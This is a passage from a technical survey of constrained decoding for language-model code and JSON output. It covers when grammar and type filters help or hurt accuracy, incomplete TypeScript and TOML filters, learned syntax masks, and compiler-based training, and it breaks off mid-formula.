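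Researchers disagree about what causes the drop. Reddy and colleagues blame the way filtering shifts probabilities. Lee and colleagues attribute it mainly to the prompt, since asking for JSON changes how a model answers even without a filter. The company dottxt argued that the original comparisons were unfair.

A common remedy is to let the model reason freely and filter only the final answer. For code, this would mean planning in ordinary language and turning the filter on where the program starts. Nguyen and colleagues tested a version that turns the filter on when the model tries to end its text, which adds fewer than 15 tokens. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 3 8B scored 71.8% when it reasoned inside filtered JSON and 77.8% when it reasoned freely first. The same change raised its score from 2.0% to 71.0% on the task of joining the last letters of four names.

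Qwen3-4B always produced readable JSON without help on a harder version of the letters task with eight names, so its scores help separate the effect of the filter from that of the format. It scored 15.3% without a filter and 15.8% with one that enforced only the format. When it reasoned freely before giving its answer in JSON, it scored 22.4% without the filter and 22.8% with it. The gap between the two ways of answering was about 7 points with or without the filter, which supports the explanation that the prompt causes the lower scores.

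### What the no-harm theorem assumes

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, filtering can't make answers worse. The theorem considers one prompt, one fixed piece of reasoning and one correct answer y*, written as a particular sequence of tokens. It assumes that y* satisfies the constraint and that the filter always leaves at least one token with a positive probability. The filtered model then gives the correct answer the probability

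P(y*) / (z₁ × … × zₙ) ≥ P(y*),

because no zₜ is greater than 1. The probability rises if the filter blocks any token with a positive probability along the path to y*.

Harm here means a lower chance of producing the correct answer in the expected format. An answer in any other format counts as wrong, even if a person could easily read it.

A programming task usually has many correct solutions, and the same inequality holds for each one, so a filter that allows every program that would pass the tests can't lower the share of programs that pass. This is also true when the generator always picks the most probable token. The filter doesn't change a valid program, because it blocks none of that program's tokens, and an invalid program would have counted as wrong anyway.

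The theorem doesn't conflict with distortion because it compares filtering with a single unfiltered attempt, whereas distortion is measured against discarding invalid attempts until a valid one appears. Suppose that 10110 is the only correct answer in the five-bit example. The model writes it with probability 1/32 with or without the filter, so filtering does no harm. Discarding invalid strings would raise the probability to 1/17. In the library example, the model calls `reduce` 10% of the time with or without the filter. Discarding invalid programs would raise this to 92%, but it would take about nine attempts on average to get a valid program.

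The Mixtral result, where compliance fell from 90% to 30%, does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem's main assumption does not hold there. The prompt asked for any binary string ending in 1, so strings of lengths the grammar ruled out still counted as correct.

The same problem can easily arise in practice. Models often wrap JSON or code in a Markdown code fence, marker lines that set it apart from ordinary text. Nguyen and colleagues count a fenced JSON answer as a failure because neither the prompt nor the schema allows the fence. Such strict grading can make filtering look very effective. When they asked Gemma 2 9B for JSON without a filter, it scored 0% on GSM8K because only 0.2% of its outputs were in the required format. With the filter, it scored 86.7%. A grader that removed the fences might have found many more correct answers in the unfiltered outputs. If the finished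 system accepts fences, the theorem applies only if the filter allows them too.

In the experiments, constraints helped most consistently when they also ruled out answers of the wrong kind. When Llama 3 8B reasoned freely on the four-name task, enforcing JSON left its score at 53.6%, but requiring exactly four letters raised it to 71.0%. Such constraints help because blocking more wrong tokens along the path to the correct answer shrinks the product that divides P(y*) in the formula, which makes that answer more likely.

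Constraints on the reasoning itself gave mixed results. Forcing Qwen3.5-4B to begin with "Let's think step by step" lowered its score on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition by 6.6 points. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes the reasoning is fixed.

Nguyen and colleagues didn't test code generation, where filters are more complex and often slower. The theorem doesn't account for running time, so a correct program generated after the deadline still counts as a success.

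## When the filter rejects valid programs

The no-harm theorem applies to a programming task only if the filter allows every program that would pass the tests. An incomplete filter can violate this condition because some of the valid programs it blocks may also be correct. The programs it allows can still compile, so a builder who checks only the compile rate could miss the harm.

### How `isPalindrome` became `isNaN`

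In June 2026, Biagiola and colleagues reported that the TypeScript type filter by Mündler and colleagues blocks any call to a function declared later in the file, although TypeScript allows this order. One task was to count the even and odd palindromes up to n. Without the filter, Gemma 2 2B wrote a loop that called `isPalindrome(i)` and declared `isPalindrome` below it, and the program compiled.

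With the filter, the model could still write `is`, because the built-in function `isNaN` starts with those letters. The filter then blocked `Palindrome`, so the model wrote `isNaN`, which tests whether a value is "not a number" and returns false for every whole number in the loop. If the rest of the loop stayed the same, both counts would always be zero. The model then tried to write the palindrome check in a new function, `isN`, but nothing calls it. The resulting program is well typed but incorrect. In other attempts, the forced `isNaN` made the model repeat the same text until it ran out of tokens or time.

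The model's preferred program was valid here, unlike in the `sumSquares` example in the previous section. The corrections for distortion can't recover it because they choose only among programs that the filter allows.

The harm does have a limit. Let c be the probability that the model writes a correct program without the filter, and b the probability that it writes a correct program that the filter blocks. Every other correct program keeps at least its original probability, so

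probability of a correct program with the filter ≥ c − b.

If 80% of a model's programs are correct and the filter blocks a quarter of those, at least 60% of the output will still be correct. The figure can be higher because some of the blocked probability goes to other correct programs. This calculation ignores limits on time and tokens.

The limit also shows that incompleteness matters only for programs the model is likely to write. If a filter rejects an obscure feature that the model never uses, the model's output stays the same.

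### Filtering every program

Biagiola and colleagues tested the type filter on the six models from the original study. They used three temperatures (0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, from least to most random) and ran every HumanEval task ten times with the filter and ten times without it, which produced about 57,000 programs. Each attempt ended after 300 seconds or 1,000 tokens, and an unfinished program counted as a failure. These are the results at temperature 0.1:

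| Model | Passed tests without filter | With filter | Compiled without filter | With filter | Hit a limit with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.7% | 32.0% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 6.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.4% | 50.5% | 92.6% | 92.7% | 7.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 67.6% | 98.3% | 94.6% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 74.8% | 68.0% | 98.3% | 95.6% | 6.0% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 50.3% | 46.5% | 92.6% | 94.9% | 4.4% |
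| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.3% | 72.3% | 98.1% | 90.9% | 3.5% |

Without the filter, at most 0.1% of attempts hit a limit.

Biagiola and colleagues also ran Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 32B on 390 MBPP tasks. The unfiltered model passed significantly more tests in 22 of the 24 combinations of model, task set and temperature, and there was no significant difference in the other two.

The filter didn't reliably raise the compile rate either. It raised the rate for CodeLlama 34B at every temperature and for Gemma 2 2B at the two highest temperatures. For Gemma 2 27B, DeepSeek Coder 33B and Qwen2.5 32B, filtered programs compiled less often than unfiltered ones at every temperature.

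Qwen2.5 32B lost 10 points because the share of programs that didn't compile rose by 7.2 points and the share that compiled but failed the tests rose by 2.8. Timeouts can account for at most 3.5 points of the loss. Biagiola and colleagues mention crashes of the filter elsewhere in the paper, and judging from their figures, these seem to account for about 3 points. At least 5.6% of Qwen's filtered programs hit no limit but still failed to compile. That is far more than the study's overall figure of 0.69%, which probably leaves out crashes.

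Biagiola and colleagues measured incompleteness directly. They took the HumanEval programs that Gemma 2 2B had written without the filter, kept the 4,231 that compiled, and ran the filter's type checker on them. The type checker rejected 982, or 23%.

With the filter, the model's average pass rate across the three temperatures fell from 32.6% to 30.1%. It would have fallen to about 25% if the rejected programs had been as likely to pass the tests as the others and the model had never found a correct alternative. The smaller drop indicates that the model often found a correct program that the filter accepted.

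The rejections were concentrated in certain tasks. On 40 of the 159 HumanEval tasks, the checker rejected all ten programs that Qwen2.5 32B wrote without the filter, even though 98% of its programs compile. On these tasks, the filtered model has to solve the problem in a way that it rarely or never does without the filter.

### Unlikely text as a warning sign

Biagiola and colleagues call the resulting shift in a model's output incompleteness bias. They measure it by the average negative log-likelihood of a program's n tokens:

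−(1/n) × Σ ln P(tᵢ | x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁).

At temperature 0.1, the unfiltered model gave filtered programs a significantly lower probability per token than it gave unfiltered programs on an average of 22% of tasks, and a higher probability on 2%. At temperature 1.0, it gave them a lower probability on 16%. For Gemma 2 2B, the difference was largest for programs that hit a limit, and it almost disappeared on tasks that the model solved both with and without the filter.

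An exact filter can also force a model to write unlikely text, so such text doesn't prove that a filter is incomplete. In a Rust example from Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, a program creates a reference, `tag`, to part of a message, changes the message, and then starts to use `tag` again, which Rust forbids. An exact filter would block the dot in `tag.starts_with`. The model could then continue only in an improbable way, by making `tag` the start of a longer name and declaring that name later.

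The count of rejected programs is therefore better evidence of incompleteness. An experiment that changes only the filter's completeness is better still, and Biagiola and colleagues ran one on a simpler language.

### Banning one space

TOML is a format for configuration files, such as those of Rust's build tool, Cargo. A typical line is `name = "Ada"`. TOML's grammar is simple enough to build a filter that blocks no valid document. This filter is complete, but it isn't sound because it can't prevent a document from defining the same key, such as `name`, twice.

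Biagiola and colleagues compared this filter with four incomplete versions. The first banned comments, the second dotted keys (a shorthand for nested data), the third all optional spaces, and the fourth only the space before the equals sign. None of these bans limits the data a document can express.

Three models each attempted 100 tasks ten times at temperature 0.1, with limits of 512 tokens and 60 seconds. Qwen3-Coder-Next, the newest and largest, has 80 billion parameters. The table shows the share of documents that matched the reference solution exactly.

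| Filter | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 40.3% | 62.5% |
| Complete | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| No comments | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| No dotted keys | 48.8% | 41.3% | 63.0% |
| No optional spaces | 33.9% | 29.2% | 15.7% |
| No space before `=` | 28.6% | 39.7% | 1.9% |

The complete filter helped most with models that made many syntax errors. Without it, 41% of Gemma's documents were invalid. Qwen2.5 32B wrote 102 invalid documents out of 1,000, but 66 of them repeated a key, which the filter couldn't prevent. Its share of valid documents rose by 3.6 points with the filter, which is consistent with the filter fixing the other 36. Apart from timeouts, Qwen3-Coder-Next made errors in only 0.2% of its documents, so the filter had almost nothing to fix.

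Banning comments or dotted keys made almost no difference, presumably because the models seldom needed them. Banning the space before the equals sign changes only one element of one grammar rule, but it nearly eliminated Qwen3-Coder-Next's exact matches. With this ban, 97% of the model's attempts hit a limit, usually the time limit. Only 2.9% of its documents were valid, but about two thirds of those matched the reference, about the same proportion as without a filter.

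The ban therefore seems to have kept the model from finishing documents, rather than making the finished ones worse. A longer time limit might have given a less extreme result, since 8.3% of the model's attempts timed out even without a filter.

Tokenization probably explains why one space matters so much. Vocabularies often have a single token for a space followed by an equals sign, and a model trained on many neatly formatted files will assign it a high probability after a key. If the filter forbids that token, the model can write `=` without the space, but it can also add more letters to the key.

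Earlier work pointed to the same problem. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev, 2024) found that many filters significantly reduce accuracy if they don't fit the way the model divides text into tokens. *Lost in Space* (2025) compared answer formats that look equivalent to people and found that performance improved by 5% to 10% when the answers used tokens that begin with a space. In a hypothetical example from Geng and colleagues, a model is about to write `89,000`, but a filter that allows only digits blocks the comma, and the model may go on to write `890000`.

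Someone writing a grammar by hand could easily leave out an optional space to keep the rules short, because the space doesn't affect a document's meaning. The TOML results show that this omission can do far more damage than leaving out a whole feature.

Biagiola and colleagues write that incomplete filters hurt small models most, but their results don't show a clear relationship with size. A capable model has less to gain from a complete filter and can still do worse with an incomplete one. In TypeScript, at temperature 0.1, the type filter lowered Qwen2.5 32B's score the most (10 points) and Gemma 2 27B's the least (2.8 points). In TOML, banning the space before the equals sign hurt the largest model most and barely affected the middle one, which lost 12 points when the filter banned all optional spaces.

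### Why the original study reported gains

Mündler and colleagues reported that the same type filter made all six models more accurate. They used temperature 1.0, so the fairest comparison is with the results of Biagiola and colleagues at that temperature. These are the shares of HumanEval programs that passed the tests:

| Model | No filter (Mündler) | No filter (Biagiola) | Filter (Mündler) | Filter (Biagiola) |
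|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.1% | 28.5% | 30.2% | 26.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.6% | 59.2% | 58.3% | 53.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 69.5% | 70.4% | 71.2% | 68.4% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 68.9% | 71.2% | 71.1% | 61.8% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 41.0% | 40.8% | 43.4% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.6% | 81.5% | 81.8% | 74.7% |

The results without a filter are close, and so are the compile rates. The disagreement is about the filtered programs.

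The limits on time and tokens were the same in both studies, so they can't explain the different results. Both studies also kept the unfinished program when time ran out, and such a program would rarely pass the tests. Mündler and colleagues made fewer runs, so their results are noisier than averages over ten runs. But noise would be unlikely to make the filter look better for every model in one study and worse for every model in the other.

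Mündler and colleagues also left out six MBPP tasks with overly broad type annotations, too few to matter much. The studies appeared about a year apart, and differences in software or hardware may have contributed. For example, a slower machine is more likely to hit the 300-second limit, and a crash counts against the filter.

The main difference is that Biagiola and colleagues filtered every program, whereas Mündler and colleagues used the filter only to regenerate compile failures. Let f be the share of unfiltered programs that don't compile, and r the share of their filtered replacements that pass the tests. The reported score is then

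c + f × r,

where c is the unfiltered score, as before. A program that doesn't compile has already failed, so replacing it can't lower the score. This procedure could never have detected the harm that Biagiola and colleagues found.

Mündler and colleagues did this to estimate the effect of a filter that supports all of TypeScript. A complete filter would block nothing in a valid program, so leaving valid programs unchanged is a fair simulation. The simulation is less accurate for invalid programs. A complete filter would keep the text before the first error and continue from there, but Mündler and colleagues regenerated those programs from the start, using a filter that still lacked many features.

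Biagiola and colleagues measured the effect of using the existing filter for every request. Their results are a better guide for deciding whether to use that filter now, but they don't show that enforcing types is harmful in itself. A filter that supported more of TypeScript might do much better.

The two sets of results are compatible, because the filter can help on a second attempt after a compile failure and still do harm on a first attempt. A developer can follow Mündler and colleagues by compiling an unfiltered program first and turning on the filter only if that fails. The relevant comparison is then with an unfiltered retry, which neither study tested.

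### Whether soundness or completeness should come first

If a filter can't be exact, its designer has to choose which kind of error to accept. Biagiola and colleagues would put soundness first, because guaranteed validity is the reason for using a filter. They would then reduce the bias by supporting more of the language or training the model to stay within what the filter allows.

Cesario (2026) takes the same position in *Language Models Need Some Space*, a research poster shown at the programming-languages conference PLDI. Cesario argues that a filter should exclude every invalid program, but that overly strict rules can make a model much worse at following the user's intent. Cesario attributes this damage to a mismatch between the language as the model represents it and the language the filter allows, and suggests reducing variation in the training data or changing the design of the language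 or the network. Cesario also co-wrote the larger study, so the poster is not independent evidence.

Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the type filter, prioritize completeness in a newer method that reports compiler errors to the model during generation. If a program calls an undeclared function, the method ignores the error until the file is finished, because the declaration may come later. It would therefore let `isPalindrome` through.

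Accepting missed errors to avoid false alarms makes sense here because the model can go back and revise its code. A later check can still catch a missed error, whereas a false alarm makes the model discard good code. An ordinary filter can't go back, so a missed error may leave it with no valid way to continue the program.

### Testing a filter for wrongful rejections

Developers can check a filter for wrongly rejected programs before using it. Geng and colleagues used the JSON Schema test suite to find invalid data that engines let through, but the suite also contains valid examples. Of its 45 categories, llama.cpp blocked valid data in 18, Outlines in 16, Guidance in 7 and XGrammar in 5.

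For a code generator, the test has four steps:

1. Generate programs without the filter from realistic prompts, and keep those that compile and pass their tests.
2. Feed each program to the filter, using the same tokens that the model produced, and record the first token that the filter blocks. This doesn't require running the network again.
3. Sort the rejections by cause, such as a call to a later function, a class, an import or a crash.
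4. Generate programs from the same prompts with and without the filter, under the limits of the finished system, and compare how many pass the tests.

The model's own programs are the best material for this test because each feature appears in them as often as the model uses it. Geng and colleagues found no simple relationship between an engine's results on the test suite and its results on real schemas, partly because some features are much more common than others. Adding human-written code from the project can reveal gaps that the sample does not.

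The second step estimates b, the largest loss the filter can cause, not counting timeouts. If the filter rejects none of 300 independent programs, the true rejection rate is probably below 1%, by the same calculation as for compile failures. The builder should also count the prompts on which the filter rejects every program.

The comparison in the fourth step should include timeouts. If the unfiltered model almost never hits a limit, as in the TypeScript study, the filter causes nearly all the filtered model's timeouts. Repeated lines or long chains of similar operations are signs of a loop.

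Recording zₜ, the total probability of the allowed tokens, at each step also helps. A very low value means that the filter has blocked tokens to which the model gave nearly all the probability, as it probably did after `is` in the palindrome program. The builder can then let the model continue from that point without the filter and compile the result. If it compiles, the filter rejected valid code.

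An engine for JSON schemas can reject an unsupported schema before generation starts, but a filter for a programming language can't detect unsupported features that early, because they appear only as the model writes the program. The filter could stop enforcing its rules when it reaches an unsupported feature and leave the rest to the compiler, but then the output would no longer be guaranteed to be valid.

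If a filter's coverage is poor, checking the finished output may work better. *Good-Enough Structured Generation* reports that popular filters cover as little as 50% of real-world JSON schemas. Validating the finished data and returning any errors to the model raised coverage to 95% on 9,558 schemas, typically adding one to three seconds per schema. JSON is common in training data, though, so this approach may work less well for rarer languages.

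## Designing a network to learn the rules

A network that has learned a language's rules doesn't need a handwritten filter, which might block valid code. In 2017 and 2018, before large pretrained models, two research groups designed networks to learn these rules. Amodio and colleagues gave their network a running record of what the program had declared. Allamanis and colleagues contrasted this approach with filtering. In *Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis* (2018), Bunel, Hausknecht and colleagues added a second network that learned a mask from examples, and compared it with a handwritten mask on the same tasks.

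### Keeping a record of declarations

Amodio and colleagues started with a recurrent network, which reads a program one item at a time and keeps a fixed-size summary of everything so far. When the network reaches `k = n;`, the declarations of `k` and `n` may be far back, and the summary may no longer include them. Training only on valid programs didn't solve this.

Ordinary software can keep the record exactly by using an attribute grammar, as described earlier, to pass a table of names and types from statement to statement. Write in(A) for the table before a statement A, and out(A) for the table after it. Three rules are enough for a simple sequence of statements:

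- If statement B follows statement A, then in(B) = out(A).
- If A is the declaration `int n;`, then out(A) is in(A) with the entry "n: int" added.
- If A declares nothing, then out(A) = in(A).

Each table depends only on code to its left, so the software can compute it before the program is finished. Attribute grammars with this property are called L-attributed, and generating a program from left to right requires an L-attributed grammar.

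At every step, the software encodes which variables the program has declared in a list of numbers called the context vector. The network takes this vector and the latest part of the program as input and predicts the grammar rule that expands the next branch of the syntax tree. Nothing forces the network to use the vector, so it has to learn during training that programs only use variables the vector marks as declared.

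### A loss that penalizes illegal predictions

Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a number that measures how bad its predictions are. The usual loss is −ln P(correct), where P(correct) is the probability the network assigns to whatever comes next in a program from the training data. This loss does not distinguish between other predictions that are legal and those that violate the rules.

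Suppose the correct next name is `n`, `m` is also declared, and `k` isn't. One network gives `n`, `m` and `k` probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The usual loss is 0.51 for both, although the second is three times as likely to break the rule by using an undeclared name.

Amodio and colleagues therefore used a loss that treats the correct choice, the other legal choices and the illegal choices differently. The extra term penalizes the network for assigning probability to illegal choices, but not for spreading it among legal ones. A simple penalty of this kind is −ln P(legal), where P(legal) is the total probability of all legal choices. In the example, it would add 0.11 to the first network's loss and 0.36 to the second's.

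### What each part contributed

The corpus consisted of 1,500 C programs. Amodio and colleagues tested two rules separately, declaration before use and matching types. For each rule, they generated 1,000 programs with each model and counted those without a violation.

With the plain network, 187 programs satisfied the declaration rule and 116 satisfied the type rule. With both the context vector and the new loss, the counts rose to 582 and 674.

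For declarations, the context vector alone multiplied the number of legal programs by 2.8, to about 520, so it accounts for most of the gain. The loss alone also produced more legal programs than the plain network. Combining the two gave the best result for both rules, but a third or more of the programs still broke the one rule being tested. Programs counted as legal could still break any of C's other rules.

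The next table shows how well each model predicted programs outside the training set. The figures are the average negative log-likelihood per token, so lower is better.

| Model | Declaration rule | Type rule |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical grammar with context | 1.813 | 7.178 |
| Plain network | 0.253 | 1.425 |
| New loss only | 0.257 | 1.471 |
| Context vector only | 0.188 | 0.779 |
| Both | 0.208 | 0.794 |

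The statistical grammar in the first row also received the context, but had no neural network. It never broke the rule, but it was a very poor model of how people wrote the code in the corpus. For the declaration rule, its figure corresponds to a typical probability of 16% for each correct token, compared with 81% for the network with both additions. It did worst on types, where the context takes many more values. For types, its figure was 1.406 on the training programs but 7.178 on new ones, because new programs often contained contexts that were rare or absent in training.

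The new loss reduced violations but made predictions slightly worse, both with and without the context vector. Amodio and colleagues argue that the plain network had overfitted, meaning it had learned accidental details of its training programs. But if the new loss had corrected overfitting, predictions on new programs should have improved. It seems instead to have traded some accuracy for fewer violations.

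### Why not use the record as a filter?

Computing the new loss requires identifying the illegal choices at every step. A filter could have used the same information to set the probability of every undeclared variable to zero, which would have prevented all violations of the declaration rule, provided that a legal choice always remained. Maddison and Tarlow's scope filter had done this for local variables three years earlier.

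Learning can still improve on a filter, because the context also helps the network choose among the legal options. If a program has declared five variables, a filter allows all five and leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. A network that receives the context can learn which ones programmers are likely to use. The context vector greatly improved predictions, especially for types, where the typical probability of a correct token rose from 24% to 46%. Some of that gain must come from moving probability away from illegal choices, which a filter would also do. Amodio and colleagues didn't test a plain network with a filter, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gain a filter would have provided.

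Learning the rules would also reduce the distortion from a filter added later. That distortion can be at most the share of programs that are invalid. That share falls from 81% for the plain network to 42% for the full design on the declaration rule, and from 88% to 33% on types.

The two uses of the record are compatible, and Maddison and Tarlow's model already combined them.

Two of Amodio's co-authors later worked on a larger study of Java, *Neural Program Generation Modulo Static Analysis* (Mukherjee, Wen and colleagues, 2021). The team chose to guide the network rather than impose hard constraints, because enforcing constraints from the top of the tree down can lead to dead ends and force the generator to discard programs. Guidance can also cover properties that no compiler requires. For example, their software gave the network a record of whether the program had used each variable yet,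 which helps the network avoid leaving variables unused.

### A network that learns its own mask

Amodio and colleagues needed someone to write the rules down. Bunel and colleagues wanted a method that would work without a grammar, and tested it on Karel, a small teaching language for controlling a robot on a grid. This Karel program repeats three actions four times:

```
def run():
  repeat(4):
    putMarker()
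    move()
    turnLeft()
```

The network received five pairs of grids, each showing the world before and after the same program ran, and had to write a program that turned the first grid in each pair into the second. Bunel and colleagues counted the network's program as correct if it also worked on a sixth pair that the network hadn't received. They generated the training programs at random.

Bunel and colleagues' handwritten mask works like the grammar filters described earlier. After `repeat(`, for example, it allows only a number from 0 to 19. They applied this mask during training as well as generation, so the network never had to learn to avoid illegal tokens. *GrammarRL* does the same with a present-day language model.

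The **learned mask** comes from a second recurrent network that runs alongside the main one, the decoder. This syntax network sees only the program so far and not the grids, so it can learn what Karel programs look like but not what a particular task requires. For each token v, it outputs a number x(v), which the software turns into a penalty:

m(v) = −exp(x(v)).

The software adds m(v) to the decoder's score for v before converting the scores into probabilities. Because m(v) = −exp(x) is always negative, it can only lower the score. Adding it multiplies the token's unnormalized probability by exp(m(v)). If x is −5, this factor is 0.993 and the mask has almost no effect. If x is 0, the factor is 0.37, and if x is 3, it is about two billionths. The factor never reaches zero, so this soft mask can make a violation extremely unlikely but can't rule it out.

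The syntax network trains together with the decoder, and its loss has an extra term:

L = −Σ m(t) = Σ exp(x(t)), where the sum runs over every token t in the training programs.

All these tokens are valid where they occur, so the term penalizes the mask for suppressing valid code. On its own, the term would favour a mask that blocks nothing. The usual loss instead rewards blocking, because suppressing any other token makes the correct one more likely. Unlike training with compiler rewards, this method needs only examples of valid programs, not a checker.

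### Learned and handwritten masks compared

Bunel and colleagues trained each version on 1 million examples and again on 10,000. They also tested a larger decoder without a mask, which had as many parameters as the decoder and syntax network together. These are the shares of tasks for which the most likely program was correct:

| Version | 1 million examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 71.91% | 12.58% |
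| Learned mask | 69.37% | 17.02% |
| Handwritten mask | 72.07% | 9.81% |
| No mask, larger network | 73.67% | 13.14% |

With 1 million examples, the handwritten mask added only 0.16 percentage points, which is fewer than eight tasks in a test set of under 5,000. The learned mask did slightly worse than no mask, and enlarging the network helped most. Bunel and colleagues conclude that a network with enough data can learn the syntax by itself.

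With 10,000 examples, the learned mask was clearly the best of the four. The larger network gained only half a point, so the extra parameters don't explain the result.

A learned mask can beat a correct handwritten one. Bunel and colleagues suggest this is because the syntax network learns which programs are likely as well as which are legal. A handwritten mask treats strange but legal tokens the same as common ones, so the decoder has to learn the difference from its 10,000 examples.

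The dataset excludes programs with pointless actions, such as a `turnLeft` immediately after a `turnRight`. This sequence is legal in Karel, so a handwritten mask allows it, but a learned mask can suppress it in every task because it never occurs in the data. Part of the learned mask's advantage may therefore come from learning patterns in this dataset rather than the rules of Karel.

The suggestion doesn't explain why the handwritten mask did worse than no mask. The no-harm theorem doesn't apply here because it compares the same network with and without a filter. Bunel and colleagues trained a separate network for each version, and training with the mask changed what the decoder learned. They report one figure for each version, so chance differences between training runs may also have contributed to the result.

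### How the two networks divided the work

After training on 1 million examples, the version with the learned mask gave only valid programs in its 50 most likely answers to each task, and 99.79% of its top 100 were valid. When Bunel and colleagues switched off the mask without retraining the decoder, none of the top 50 and only 0.04% of the top 100 were valid.

A decoder can still learn much of Karel's syntax without a mask. The version trained that way got 71.91% of the tasks right, so at least that share of its top answers were valid. When the two networks trained together, the decoder specialized in choosing tokens that fit the grids, while the other network handled the syntax. A generator normally still works with its filter switched off, but the jointly trained decoder needed its mask.

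The perfect score is also only a measurement on fewer than 5,000 tasks, so it can't rule out a true failure rate of 0.06%.

Bunel and colleagues also compared the learned and handwritten masks token by token while the model wrote one program. The masks mostly agreed. Where they differed, the learned mask could make two kinds of error:

- If it allows an illegal token, the decoder can still avoid the mistake by giving that token a low score.
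- If it forbids a legal token, the decoder can't bring it back. In principle a high enough score could outweigh the penalty, but with x at 3 the token would need a lead of about 20 points, enough to make it hundreds of millions of times as likely as its rivals.

The first kind of error makes the mask unsound, and the second makes it incomplete. Most of the wrongly forbidden tokens were rare in the training data. The extra loss term does little to stop the mask from forbidding them, because it counts a token only when that token appears in a training program.

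Bunel and colleagues see an advantage in this, since a mask trained on enough real programs would steer the generator away from nonsensical ones. But it could also steer the generator away from a valid construct that a user needs, just because few programs contain it. The TypeScript filter that turned `isPalindrome` into `isNaN` caused the same kind of harm. Omissions are also harder to find in a learned mask, where they are hidden in the weights, than in a handwritten filter, which a developer can read.

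Karel is also a very easy test of learned syntax because it has only 52 tokens and no variables, so the mask never had to cover scope or types. Later work on the same benchmark went beyond syntax. According to *Latent Execution for Neural Program Synthesis* (2021), one successor ran the unfinished program at each step and used the result to guide the next step.

### What large pretrained models have changed

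Mukherjee and colleagues' Java study shows an intermediate stage. They trained a recurrent network with 63 million parameters on 1.57 million Java methods to write the missing body of a method. The network received a much fuller record than Amodio's, including the types each call expects and whether each variable has a value yet. They compared it with pretrained transformers, the kind of network behind almost all current language models. A transformer can look back directly at any earlier token, so it doesn't depend on a single summary.

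| Model | Parses | Correct use of variables | Correct types | Passes every check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network without the record | 100% | 18% | 14% | 13% |
| Recurrent network with the record | 100% | 99.7% | 97% | 86% |
| CodeGPT (125 million parameters) | 97% | 91% | 88% | 68% |
| GPT-Neo (1.3 billion) | 98% | 91% | 88% | 65% |
| Codex (not trained further on this data) | 96% | 89% | 91% | 47% |

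The columns for variables and types are averages over individual checks, so a method can score well on both and still fail a check. The recurrent networks' programs always parse because the networks build them from grammar rules.

The record greatly helped the recurrent network, but the experiment exaggerates its value. Mukherjee and colleagues replaced the names of parameters and other variables with randomly assigned numbered slots, whereas a transformer reads the real names in the surrounding code. Without the record, the recurrent network had no information about which of the ten parameter slots were in use, and only 11% of its parameter uses were valid, about what guessing would give for a method with one parameter.

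The transformers had learned most of the rules from text alone, even though they had to handle all of Java and the recurrent network handled only part of it. They still used variables wrongly about 10% of the time, and slightly fewer methods passed from the larger GPT-Neo model than from a version a tenth of its size. Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that transformers couldn't yet learn the intricate rules of a general-purpose language. They also noted that a powerful enough network with enough data could in theory do without the record.

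Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, show how a transformer can build such a record by itself. They trained a small transformer from scratch on 450,000 artificial programs with lines such as `k=2`, `j=k` and `w=j`. Each program ends with a query for the value of one variable, which may take up to four steps to trace, and includes other lines as distractors.

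At first the network output random numbers and was right about 12% of the time. Its accuracy then jumped to 56% because it had learned to answer with the number on the first or second line, which was often correct. Much later in training, it learned to follow the chain of assignments, and its accuracy on new programs rose above 99.9%.

To check how it did this, Wu and colleagues replaced parts of the network's internal state with values from a program that was identical except for the starting number. When they made the replacements at the right points along the chain, the network gave the other program's answer. It had learned to use its internal state as a memory for looking up variables, although its design did not include one. The experiment tested reading programs rather than writing them, but the context vector was also meant to keep track of variables.

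Larger models show a similar ability in practice. In a study by Nogueira and colleagues, each model wrote roughly 8,000 C++ contest programs without being given a table of names. Qwen2.5 14B made 160 undeclared-variable errors and 569 type errors. Qwen2.5-Coder, a model of the same size with extra training on code, made 40 and 227. The larger and newer gpt-oss-120b made 1 and 30.

For widely used languages, training on more code has largely replaced the special network designs of 2017 and 2018. Types have remained harder to learn than syntax, as Mündler and colleagues' TypeScript results showed.

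Data can still be scarce for a new language or a company's private library, as it was in Bunel and colleagues' smaller experiment. Their result suggests that explicit help with syntax could matter more in these cases, but a network trained from scratch on 10,000 Karel programs is very different from a model already trained on dozens of languages. Developers can now also put the missing information in the prompt instead of redesigning the network. The syntax summary that helped GPT-5 write Cangjie served a similar purpose to the context vector, and neither forced the network to use the information it provided.

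## Training with penalties and compiler rewards

A developer can also change how a model is trained without changing its architecture. Training on valid programs isn't enough to ensure valid output. In *Energy-Based Models for Code Generation under Compilability Constraints*, Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2021) trained a language model with 117 million parameters on short Python functions, all of which compiled. Only 56% of the functions it generated compiled.

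### Why valid examples aren't enough

The usual loss, −ln P(correct), scores one token at a time, but a compiler accepts or rejects the whole program. If a network gives illegal tokens a total probability of 0.6% at every step, a 100-token function will be free of violations only about 55% of the time. Moving all of that probability to legal tokens would lower the loss by only about 0.006 per token, since −ln 0.994 ≈ 0.006. Slightly better guesses at variable names could lower it by much more, so training on this loss does little to reduce the rare mistakes that stop a program from compiling.

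During this training, the network also predicts each token from the human-written code that precedes it, so it never gets feedback on a whole program of its own. Unlike the loss that Amodio and colleagues used, a training signal from a compiler doesn't require a list of the illegal choices at every step, because the compiler only checks finished programs.

### A target that keeps only programs that compile

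Korbak and colleagues started by defining the distribution that they wanted the model to learn. Let a(x) be the probability that the original model writes program x, and let b(x) be 1 if x compiles and 0 if it doesn't. The target is

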